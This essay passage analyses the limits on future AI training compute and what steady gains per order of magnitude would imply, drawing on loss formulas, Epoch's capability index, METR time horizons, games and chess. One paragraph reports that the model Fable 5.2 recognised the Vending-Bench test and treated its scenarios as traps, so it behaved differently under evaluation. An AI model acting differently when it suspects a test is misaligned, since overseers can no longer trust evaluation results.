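| Absorbed sunlight, near Landauer | 17.4 | 25 | 44 | 92 |
| The Sun's output, today's efficiency | 19.4 | 28 | 48 | 102 |
| The Sun's output, CMOS limit | 23.1 | 33 | 58 | 122 |
| The Sun's output, near Landauer | 26.9 | 38 | 67 | 142 |

The two faster rates can't last, because runs would need all the world's chips by about the end of 2030 and spending would outgrow the world economy within a decade. The 0.4 rate isn't stable either. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold a year in 2023, or 0.78 orders of magnitude, before slowing to 2.5-fold, or 0.4 orders.

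Energy would interrupt either trend early. At today's efficiency, a training run that used the world's entire primary energy supply would be 6.1 orders of magnitude above the reference run. If efficiency improves 40% a year, it adds 0.15 orders a year, and the rest of the growth has to come from more power. Within 11 years, a single run would then need as much energy as today's entire world supply if compute grows 0.7 orders a year, or within 24 years if it grows 0.4. World energy supply grew 1.7% in 2025.

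Sharma reaches a similar conclusion by extending training compute to 2035. He starts from 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, slightly below the reference run. Growth of 3.5-fold a year leads to 10^31.4 FLOP, and tenfold growth to 10^35.5. If the energy for training rises 100-fold to 1,000-fold by 2035, the slower path needs an efficiency of around 10^14 FLOP/J. The faster path, which Sharma treats as a stress test, needs 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/J, close to the thermodynamic limit for ordinary computing.

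Efficiency gains may also slow down as they approach a limit. In GATE, Epoch makes the growth of both hardware and software efficiency proportional to the number of orders left. If research effort would otherwise sustain a constant rate, the time to use up a given share of the orders is

**years = (total orders ÷ starting rate) × ln(1 ÷ share remaining)**

For 12 orders of magnitude of software progress starting at 0.48 a year, the first half would take 17 years on this curve, compared with 13 at a constant rate. Reaching 90% would take 58 years instead of 23. Epoch chose the curve for convenience and has no evidence that software will follow it, but the curve shows how much assuming a constant rate can understate the time.

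Growth could also be faster than in any of these columns if AI and robots took over the building of chips and power stations. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury, solar collectors multiply 700-fold every five years, or 0.57 orders of magnitude a year, and efficiency gains of 40% a year would bring the total to 0.72. Sustaining today's 0.7 orders a year up to the Sun's output would therefore require self-replicating machines that multiply about as fast as these collectors, starting now.

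## What a constant gain per order adds up to

The number of remaining orders of magnitude limits how much compute can grow, not how much models would improve. The simplest assumption is that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, which could mean either a fixed number of points or a fixed percentage.

Under a logarithmic law, each order adds a fixed number of points:

**score = a + b × log10(compute)**

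Here a is a constant and b is the gain per order. If b is 10, twenty orders add 200 points. Under a power law, each order changes the measure by a fixed percentage:

**measure = A × compute^k**

Each order of magnitude of compute multiplies the measure by 10^k. If k is 0.3, the measure doubles with each order, and twenty orders multiply it by about a million. If k is negative, the measure shrinks towards zero, so all future reductions together can't exceed its present value.

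A power law and a logarithmic law can describe the same progress. If each order of magnitude of compute doubles the length of the tasks a model can finish, task length in hours follows a power law, while the number of doublings grows logarithmically, by one per order. A claim that AI improves by a constant amount per order is therefore meaningless without a unit.

Test scores can't rise by a constant amount per order indefinitely, because they stop at 100%. Suppose each order multiplies a model's odds of solving a problem by ten. A model that starts at odds of 1 to 10, or 9%, will reach 50%, 91%, 99% and 99.9% over the next four orders. The odds follow a power law, so their logarithm rises by the same amount with each order, but the percentage rises quickly at first and then hardly at all.

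### How much prediction error is left

Loss, the prediction error that training reduces, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Hoffmann and colleagues, who derived the Chinchilla rule in 2022, fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

**loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ tokens^0.28**

No model can remove the 1.69 term, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which falls as models grow and train on more data. If a developer divides compute between parameters and tokens to minimise loss, both terms shrink with the same power of compute, 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28) = 0.154. Each extra order of magnitude of compute then cuts the reducible loss by 30%, since 10^-0.154 = 0.70.

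For the reference run, the formula's best split is 680 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10^14 tokens. The parameter term is then 0.038 and the token term 0.047, so the reducible loss is 0.085. Removing all of it would raise the geometric average of the probability the model gives to the correct next token from 16.9% to 18.5%.

That best split uses about 180 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the Chinchilla rule of 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from a graph in the 2022 paper and found errors in the original fit. Their own fit has an irreducible loss of 1.82 and implies about 16 tokens per parameter at the size of the reference run. It leaves a reducible loss of only 0.047, but that loss falls faster, by 34% per order.

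| Orders above the reference run | Reducible loss, original fit | Reducible loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| 20 | 0.00007 | 0.00001 |

With either fit, the first five orders of magnitude of added compute remove more than 80% of the reducible loss, and the first twenty remove over 99.9%. In the original fit, the first order of magnitude lowers the loss by 0.025 and the twentieth by only 0.00003, although each removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss.

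These totals extrapolate far beyond the original experiments, whose largest models had about 16 billion parameters. The two fits already differ by almost a factor of two at the reference run. The totals also apply only to one kind of text and one training method. A developer who trains on different data or uses reinforcement learning can improve a model in ways this loss doesn't measure.

### Points on a capability index

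A broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 tests, or benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years before the best models score close to 100%. Epoch links easy benchmarks to hard ones through models that have taken both, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI gives the formula as

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))**

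Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. Each additional point of capability multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, so if each order of magnitude of compute adds a constant number of index points, the odds grow as a power of compute.

Equal steps on the index therefore don't produce equal steps in test scores. In Epoch's data, GPT-4 had an index value of 125.7, GPT-4.1 had 136.3 and Grok 4 had 145.9, steps of about ten points. On mock olympiad-qualifying maths problems, the three models scored 1%, 38% and 84%. On FrontierMath, a much harder maths benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored 6% and Grok 4 scored 12%. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on school-level word problems, which left later models little room to improve.

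Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The scale has no maximum, and a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it.

Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Training compute has grown by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so if compute accounts for the whole rise, the gain is 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 points per order. But algorithms improved too. If they became three times as efficient each year, effective compute grew by 1.18 orders a year and the gain was 12 points per order. If they became six times as efficient, the gain was 9.5 points per order. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* couldn't rule out a fiftyfold yearly improvement in efficiency, which would lower the gain to 6 points per order.

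Comparing Llama models of different sizes within a family, as that paper did, gives a more direct estimate. Meta trained the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same number of tokens, so the larger one took ten times as much compute. They score 98.4 and 113.6 on Epoch's index, a gain of 15 points per order. For Llama 3.1, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters took about 1.7 orders more compute and raised the score from 115.4 to 129.0, or 8 points per order.

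Those scores are uncertain, with 90% intervals as wide as 17 points for the smaller models. Meta also trained every model in a family on about the same amount of text, rather than the amount best for each. Still, the family comparisons support a figure closer to 10 points per order than to 20.

The newest record is 173.4, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, who puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. Epoch's trend line, extended to mid-November 2026, gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. The record is therefore near the top of the range but doesn't clearly break the trend. It is 47 points above GPT-4's current value of 126.2, which provides a yardstick for the totals:

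| Basis for the estimate | Points per order | Points over 20 orders | Multiple of the rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute gets all the credit | 20 | 400 | 8.5 |
| Llama 2 family | 15 | 300 | 6.4 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 12 | 240 | 5.0 |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 9.5 | 190 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 family | 8 | 160 | 3.4 |

Except for the first row, these totals count only gains from compute, not from better algorithms. Twelve orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, if that much is possible, would add 60% to them.

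The index can't show what a score 190 or 400 points above the present record would mean. Models would reach 100% on every current benchmark long before then, so Epoch would have to keep adding harder ones. Epoch AI (2025) describes the index as covering models whose training compute differs by a factor of 100,000, or five orders of magnitude. Twenty more orders would extend the line beyond the data by four times the range they cover.

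Measuring progress by loss gives a much smaller total. The reference run used 1.4 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-4, which lowers the loss by 0.053 in the original formula. Grok 4 scored 21 points more than GPT-4 on the index. If compute accounts for the whole gain, a logarithmic law gives 15 points per order, or 300 more over twenty orders. But if the index rises linearly as loss falls, removing the 0.085 of reducible loss that remains would add only 33 points, or 27 with the refit. The two models are too close in compute for their scores to show which relationship is right.

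Fable 5.2 is already 26 points above Grok 4, nearly the largest gain possible if scores rise linearly as loss falls. That makes the linear relationship look doubtful, though an unknown part of the gain comes from reinforcement learning and other changes that the loss formula doesn't cover.

### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of tasks they can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon.

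When Epoch launched its index, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months. An index score that grows with the logarithm of compute therefore corresponds to a time horizon, in hours, that grows as a power of compute.

The time horizon doubles roughly every four months, or three times a year. Effective compute grows by 1.18 to 1.48 orders of magnitude a year, so the time horizon doubles about 2 to 2.5 times per order, becoming four to six times as long. Over twenty orders, it would double 41 to 51 times, growing by a factor of 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^15.

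If a model starts with tasks that take a person eight hours, it would end up with tasks that take between 7 billion and 9 trillion years of human work, at 2,000 hours a year. The world's workforce of roughly 3.6 billion people would need about two years for the shorter tasks and 2,500 years for the longer ones. Nobody could check a model's score on either, because the measure depends on knowing how long the tasks take people.

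The calculation tests the extrapolation by showing what a constant gain over the whole range would imply. Either the doublings must slow down, or hours of human work must stop being a meaningful unit before the twenty orders are complete. Progress could continue in either case. A model that could do any task people can set would have no time horizon left to measure, but it might still improve at things no person can do.

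The total is too sensitive to small errors in the slope to be a forecast. If the number of doublings per order were 10% lower, the total would shrink by a factor of 17 to 34. The same error in a slope measured in index points would change the total by only 10%.

The relationship between the two units also seems to have changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by only 40% in October 2024. If both figures are right, a doubling of the time horizon now corresponds to about a third more index points than before. A constant gain in one unit would therefore not have been constant in the other, even over a few years.

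Some measures don't show the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four and found that three sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which was based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives a model five attempts and no external tools. This may be because developers have focused recent reinforcement learning on other kinds of task. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

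### Differences between human experts

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to express the gain in terms of human ability. He considered AI systems that already match top human researchers and asked what another tenfold increase in effective compute from better algorithms would make possible. A developer could use it to run more copies, run them faster or make each one more capable.

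Greenblatt guesses that one order could give three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a quality improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs), all together. An SD measures how spread out a group is around its average. If ability in a profession follows a bell curve, someone one SD above the median is better than 84% of the profession, and someone two SDs above is better than 98%. In a profession of two million people, four SDs above the median is about 63rd place, and five SDs is slightly above the best person.

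He also offers a version in which each order of magnitude improves quality twentyfold in rank, such as from 2,000th to 100th in a profession. Beyond first place, each further gain means matching the best person from an imaginary population twenty times larger.

His own example covers six orders, his median estimate for the first year after AI takes over AI research. Extending it to twenty is arithmetic, and he doesn't propose it:

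| Gain | Per order | Over 6 orders | Over 20 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | × 3 | × 730 | × 3.5 billion |
| Speed of each copy | × 1.25 | × 3.8 | × 87 |
| Quality, in SDs | + 1.2 | + 7.2 | + 24 |
| Quality, in rank (alternative) | × 20 | × 6 × 10^7 | × 10^26 |

Each order of magnitude of compute multiplies the number of copies and their speed by constant factors, and adds a constant number of standard deviations (SDs) to their quality. In Greenblatt's example of six orders of magnitude, 20,000 copies running at 50 times human speed become about 20 million running at 200 times human speed. Each copy is then about six SDs better than the best people, which is more than the gap between an average professional and the best in a field of two million.

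The two versions of quality diverge quickly outside the human range. Adding 24 SDs to a starting point five SDs above the median would correspond to the best of about 10^184 people. The rank version, which starts from first place among two million, would correspond to the best of about 10^32. Even the smaller number is far more people than have ever lived, so neither version describes a possible human.

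Greenblatt prefers SDs, partly because of Go. He thinks the best Go program anyone could build today with 10^25 FLOP would be three to eight orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond the point where programs first beat the best human. He expects it to beat even the best player from a billion Earths, a stronger result than the rank version predicts. But he thinks the rank version may be more accurate around the top of the human range, where SDs seem to predict faster progress than AI has made.

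He says his figure of 1.2 SDs has "huge error bars". GPT-4 scored about one SD higher than GPT-3.5 on exams with known human results. The gains ranged from 0.5 SDs on the SAT to 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test. He estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about one SD higher than the previous model in competitive programming and mathematics, and he thinks each step took roughly ten times the compute.

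Other comparisons give larger gains. Greenblatt gets 2 to 4 SDs per order from AlphaGo Zero's training curve, or closer to 1 if the program can't search ahead during a game. The correlation between brain size and intelligence test scores suggests 2 to 6 SDs per order. A range of 1 to 6 SDs per order gives 20 to 120 SDs over 20 orders.

The exam and programming results seem the most relevant evidence because they come from language models, but they cover only a few orders of magnitude. They also concern tests with clear answers, which suit reinforcement learning unusually well. Exam-takers don't all belong to one profession, and Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes SDs from the general population with SDs within a field.

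### From scores to effects on the world

None of these units measures a model's effects outside tests. Epoch AI warns that although its index is linear, other things people care about may not be linear in index points.

Suppose a job has twenty steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. Its success rate rises to 12% at 90% per step, 82% at 99%, and 98% at 99.9%. Each improvement multiplies the odds of getting a single step right by about ten, so each could add the same number of index points. But an employer would gain much more from the improvement from 90% to 99% than from either of the others.

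Better models also help less when something other than thinking limits the work. Greenblatt expects his more capable systems to outcompete people in fields that mainly need cognitive labour, which he thinks includes most important fields. In AI research, the best scientists seem to achieve much more than typical ones, so he expects returns to continue somewhat beyond the human range. But he thinks they could plausibly diminish steeply soon after that, and in some fields being six standard deviations better than the best person may bring little. Taking Mercury apart has a physical bottleneck, because better planning can't make its surface radiate more heat at a given temperature.

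An average can also rise while a model gets worse at some tasks. Fable 5.2 holds the index record, but thezvi reports that it scored 85.6% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%. On a benchmark of legal work, Fable 5.2 reached 7.2%, up from 6.4%. It also made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which thezvi takes as evidence that it can handle tasks no earlier model could.

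Fable 5.2 also did poorly on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated business for a year. Andon Labs, which runs the test, found that the model negotiated worse, paying 40% more for its stock, and placed orders too small to qualify for bulk discounts. This was partly because it recognised the benchmark and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps, so the result may be a poor guide to how it would run a real business.

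## Whether the gain per order would stay constant

To add up a constant gain over twenty orders of magnitude, we have to assume that it holds over a much wider range than anyone has measured. The models on Epoch AI's index span about five orders of magnitude in training compute. In their 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that some trends in loss spanned more than seven. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) followed chess programs from 1957 to 2019, while the computing power the programs used grew by eight orders. Twenty more orders would be two and a half times that range.

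The gain may not be constant even within the measured range. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to each family of Llama models and noted that better algorithms might change the slope, which they had too little data to test. Epoch AI's index scores allow a rough check of whether the slope changes with scale. Meta trained both models in each pair below on about the same amount of text, so compute grew in proportion to the number of parameters:

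| Family | Smaller pair (parameters) | Points per order | Larger pair (parameters) | Points per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7 to 13 billion | 15 | 33 to 65 billion | 10 |
| Llama 2 | 7 to 13 billion | 27 | 13 to 70 billion | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 70 billion | 11 | 70 to 405 billion | 5 |

In all three families, the larger pair of models gained less per order of magnitude. This is only weak evidence of a decline, because the 90% intervals of the two scores overlap in every pair. A larger model trained on the same text also gains less than it would if the amount of text increased with model size.

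### Games, where researchers can see the ceiling

Board games are a cleaner test because researchers can train hundreds of players with little compute and, for small games, compare them with perfect play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained them with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program plays against itself. The program searches through possible moves to improve on the network's first choice, and the network learns to imitate the improved choice.

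Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and limited training to 10^12 FLOP on the smallest and 10^17 on the largest. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and rated them by playing about 700 million games between them. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best networks also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

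The ratings followed the same pattern on every board. Networks trained with very little compute played no better than chance. Above some threshold, the best rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which multiplies the odds of winning by 18, until it reached perfect play. By Jones's fitted formula, the rating on the 9×9 board rises between about 4 × 10^12 and 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, a range of 3.6 orders of magnitude. Compute above the upper figure doesn't raise the rating further, and the reference run is 10.5 orders of magnitude above it.

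Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so play on a larger board can keep improving with more compute. Jones could predict the results on larger boards from those on smaller ones. If the pattern continued far beyond the boards he tested, the reference run's compute would be enough for perfect play on a board of about 21×21, and twenty more orders of magnitude would be enough for 45×45. The gain per order falls to zero on any one board once play is perfect, but each order would still add 1.2 rows to the largest board that could be played perfectly.

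Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same steady rise and sudden stop in Connect Four and Pentago, two games about lining up pieces. But both games gained only about 220 Elo points per order, less than half of what Jones found, and they didn't know why. Jones made his networks both wider and deeper as compute grew, while Neumann and Gros kept the depth fixed, so the difference may come from the networks rather than the games.

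Ratings can also start to fall while play is still far from perfect. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks of different sizes on checkers and Oware, a seed-capturing board game. As network size increased, ratings rose and then fell. Perfect play couldn't explain the fall, because Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings. In both games, many lines of play lead to relatively few endings, so late positions come up unusually often in training. The largest networks got better at these positions and worse at the early ones, which matter more for winning. The experiment varied network size rather than total compute, but it shows that the mix of training data can stop progress long before a task is mastered.

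### Why chess gives two different answers

Thompson and colleagues found that, over the whole history of computer chess, programs gained 242 Elo points per order of magnitude of computing power, with no obvious slowdown over eight orders. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. In Go the gain was 246 points. IBM's engineers had assumed about 200 for chess when they planned Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. But faster hardware and better programs arrived together, so some of the gain attributed to hardware probably came from the programmers' work.

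A single program given more computing time per move shows a different pattern. In *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, a thread on a chess programmers' forum, a user played Stockfish, a leading chess program, against copies of itself that could examine only half as many positions per move. Doubling from 200 to 400 positions gained 111 Elo points, doubling from 800 to 1,600 gained 404, and doubling from 25,600 to 51,200 gained 201. In a larger test of more than 110,000 games, described in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, the gain from each doubling kept shrinking until the curve was almost flat. The flattest part, at 256 million positions per move, is based on only a few hundred games.

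Some of that decline comes from the way Elo handles draws, as chess programmers pointed out in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. Suppose the stronger program wins 10% of games, loses 1% and draws the rest. Its lead is 31 Elo points if draws count as half a win, but 400 points if only decisive games count. Strong programs draw often, so a program can keep getting better at avoiding losses while its rating hardly changes. One of the programmers found that when draws were excluded, the gain per doubling of processor time still shrank, but much less.

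The chess results suggest that a long, straight trend can consist of many curves that each flatten. Programmers kept replacing old programs with ones that could make better use of faster machines. A formula fitted to one program would have missed the longer trend. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) used a formula whose slope can change, and it accurately extrapolated how a Hex player from Jones's experiments improved with more search. Such a formula can follow a bend once it starts to appear in the data, but it can't predict the next invention.

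### The case that gains are shrinking

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that cheap AI models will eventually perform almost as well as expensive ones. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit equally from better hardware, at 1.4-fold a year, and better algorithms, at 2.8-fold. With the loss formula of the Chinchilla researchers, in which each order of magnitude removes about 30% of the reducible loss, the bigger spender's advantage first widens and then shrinks:

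**years until the advantage peaks = ln[ln(total growth) ÷ ln(shared growth)] ÷ [0.155 × ln(growth in spending)]**

Total growth is 14-fold a year and shared growth is 3.9-fold, so the advantage peaks after 3.3 years. Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years if loss declines more slowly, as Kaplan and colleagues had found.

The shrinking advantage follows from the formula, so the argument depends on whether differences in loss reflect differences in ability. Gundlach and colleagues looked for convergence in scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use had been rapidly catching up with the best models. But the argument is about training compute, and when they used parameter counts as a rough proxy for it, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, a result they called inconclusive.

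They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. With a 5% chance of error, the answer is

**tokens needed = 2.65 ÷ difference in loss**

Gundlach and colleagues treat a rising number as a sign that two models are becoming hard to tell apart. The same formula can also express progress. If one model is replaced by a perfect predictor, the difference is the other model's reducible loss. The observer needs about 31 tokens to detect the shortcomings of a model trained with the reference run's compute, 1,100 tokens after ten more orders of magnitude, and 38,000 after twenty. The loss shrinks by 30% per order, but the length of text needed to expose the model grows by 43% per order and never slows down. (This uses the original loss formula and an observer who knows the true probabilities, which no real observer does.)

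*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025), an opinion piece, estimates that another order of magnitude of compute would add only 1 to 2 points on MMLU-Pro. Shukla fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25. The curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 FLOP and levels off near 95%. Shukla uses 90% as a proxy for human-level general intelligence.

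Any score with a maximum of 100% must eventually flatten, even if the odds of a correct answer keep rising steadily. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can also keep scores below 100%, as Ho and colleagues note, so a plateau near 95% may result from errors in the test.

The curve also flattens too quickly because Shukla uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute. In the Chinchilla formula, 0.34 is the exponent for parameters, and the exponent for compute is 0.154. With an exponent of 0.34, each order of magnitude of compute would remove 54% of the reducible loss instead of 30%. The gain of 1 to 2 points per order applies to only part of the curve. Shukla gives gains of about 12 points per order at 10^25 FLOP, 3 at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27.

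Existing models contradict the 90% threshold. GPT-4 used about twice the 10^25 FLOP that is supposedly enough, Llama 3.1-405B nearly four times and Grok 4 about fifty times. Yet Shukla reports that curves fitted directly to the models of the time stayed below 90%. The error probably comes from Claude 4.1, whose compute figure has to be a guess because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' training compute.

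Progress since then also makes it hard to believe that AI reached a limit in 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 scores 144.4 on Epoch's index, 18 points more than GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released ten months after Opus 4.1, scores 162.5, another 18 points higher. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that rise came from compute. MMLU-Pro scores couldn't have reflected most of it, because the leading models had little room left to improve on that test.

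### What a trillion times more compute might do

The opposite view starts from what much more compute might make possible. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagined that every computer had become a trillion times faster in 2016. OpenAI would then have trained GPT-3 with 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23, as would DeepMind with AlphaStar, its system for the video game StarCraft. Kokotajlo asked what people could build with that much compute and the ideas of 2020, and how likely any of it was to transform the world.

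He regarded the second question as the main dispute behind forecasts of AI progress, because it separates people who think more compute would be enough from those who think new ideas are essential. He strongly favoured the first view. In support, he described systems he called "intuition pumps", which were meant to make the possibility vivid rather than to measure what each order of magnitude of compute would add.

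Developers have since carried out part of this experiment, though with changing methods. Grok 4's training run used 3.7 orders more compute than Kokotajlo's round figure for GPT-3. If algorithms became three to six times as efficient each year in the five years between the two models, effective compute rose by six to eight of his twelve orders. The earlier step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was roughly similar in size. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate it at five to six orders of effective training compute. GPT-2 was barely coherent, while GPT-4 could answer questions fluently and had broader general knowledge than any living person.

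Those results show that several orders of magnitude of compute in a row can bring large gains, but not that one method would have kept improving. The LSTM, the usual design for language models before 2017, fell further behind the transformer as compute grew. A developer who gave an LSTM a trillion times more compute might have wasted much of it.

### Why small improvements in loss may matter

The loss formula gives an average over all text, which can hide large changes in ability. Very little ordinary text depends on elementary arithmetic, so learning it barely changes a model's average loss. But as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict those few tokens well.

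Michaud and colleagues turned this idea into a theory in 2023. They supposed that a model learns separate skills, starting with those used most often in predicting its training data, and that each skill takes up a fixed amount of the model's capacity. A model with ten times as many parameters can then learn ten times as many skills. Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters grow 3.2-fold with each order of magnitude of compute, so the number of skills more than triples. Each order of magnitude still reduces the loss by less than the one before, because the newly learned skills are used less often.

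Neumann and Gros found partial support for the theory in games. Their networks made the smallest errors on the most common positions in Connect Four, even though those positions were the hardest for a conventional program to solve. But the errors grew smoothly as positions became rarer, with no sharp divide between learned and unlearned positions. Board positions share patterns, so they probably aren't the separate skills the theory assumes.

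The value of the rarer skills is a separate question. A skill that appears once in a billion tokens could be the spelling of an obscure surname or a step in an important proof. The theory is compatible with falling returns if most rare skills are trivial, but returns could rise if research depends on combining many of them. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* makes the related argument that nobody can be confident a model won't learn a powerful technique that would help it predict text. That is a good reason to distrust claims of a hard limit, but it doesn't show that training will find the technique.

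### Whether new methods restart the curve

Gundlach and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that learn to predict a fixed body of text. They are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning or synthetic data, which change what a model learns. The best evidence so far comes from reasoning models. Since they appeared, the top score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

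If training compute grew equally fast in both cases, the slower rate is about 9 points per order instead of 20. The comparison exaggerates the effect of better training, because reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. The timing is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues' statistical test put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. On simulated data with no acceleration, the test still detected one 38% of the time on average.

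New methods can keep overall progress steady even if each one eventually has diminishing returns, as happened with chess programs. But nobody knows how many useful methods remain to be found, and two years of reasoning models is too short a record to tell how often a change of that size will occur.

More capable systems might find new methods faster, but that would add more orders of magnitude each year without changing the gain from each one. Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects six orders of effective compute in the first year after AI takes over AI research. That would use up half of the 12 orders of algorithmic progress that Forethought estimates are possible, so the pace couldn't last long.

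### Problems that outgrow any computer

Some problems become harder so quickly that even twenty orders of magnitude make little difference. The simplest example is guessing a secret key by trying every possibility. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so twenty orders allow only log2(10^20) ≈ 66 more bits. If testing a key took only one operation, the reference run's compute would be enough to try every 89-bit key, and twenty more orders would be enough to try every 155-bit key, and therefore every 128-bit key. A 256-bit key would need 50 orders more than the reference run, far beyond the 27 or so that the Sun's output might allow for a year-long run.

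The work of looking ahead in chess grows similarly. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so examining every line one half-move further takes 35 times as much work. Twenty orders of magnitude more compute would allow 20 ÷ log10(35) = 13 more half-moves, or six or seven moves by each player. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that can't affect the choice of move, at best doubles this to 26 half-moves. Searching every line of an 80-half-move game without pruning would take about 10^123 positions.

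Simulations improve faster, but still slowly compared with the compute they use. Doubling the resolution of a weather model in all three dimensions requires eight times as many cells and time steps half as long, so it takes sixteen times the compute. Since compute grows with the fourth power of resolution, twenty more orders of magnitude would improve resolution by a factor of 10^5, shrinking cells from 10 kilometres wide to 10 centimetres.

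Real applications show why such trends can't continue for twenty orders. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power improved predictions of protein structure by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. Twenty orders would add 134 points, more than the whole scale. BP's success rate in drilling for oil rose by 43 percentage points per order, so even a company starting from zero would reach 100% in less than two and a half orders.

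### When a better method can help

A better method needs less compute when a problem has structure it can exploit. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions per second. Stockfish can beat a player of top human strength by examining fewer than 100,000 positions per move, according to *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*. That is 3.3 orders of magnitude fewer than Deep Blue examined in even one second. Stockfish evaluates positions better and spends less time on bad moves. It doesn't play perfectly, but it only has to play better than its opponent to win.

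Keys are different because cryptographers design them to have no such structure. A wrong guess gives no hint about which key to try next, so a more intelligent guesser has no advantage unless the design has a flaw. Most scientific and practical problems fall between chess and a well-designed key. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures without simulating every atom as a protein folds, but it depended on decades of laboratory data to learn how.

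Chaos limits prediction even when the method is perfect, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements 10^5 times as accurate would extend the forecast by about a month, or 17 doublings. More compute can't supply those measurements, and errors in small eddies grow much faster, so the real gain would be smaller. A better method may still predict how much rain usually falls in July, even if it can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon.

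Missing data is an even firmer limit. If two theories fit every existing observation equally well, no amount of thinking can show which is true. A more capable system could design an experiment to distinguish the theories, and might need fewer experiments than people would, but someone still has to run them.

### What a distant limit says about capability

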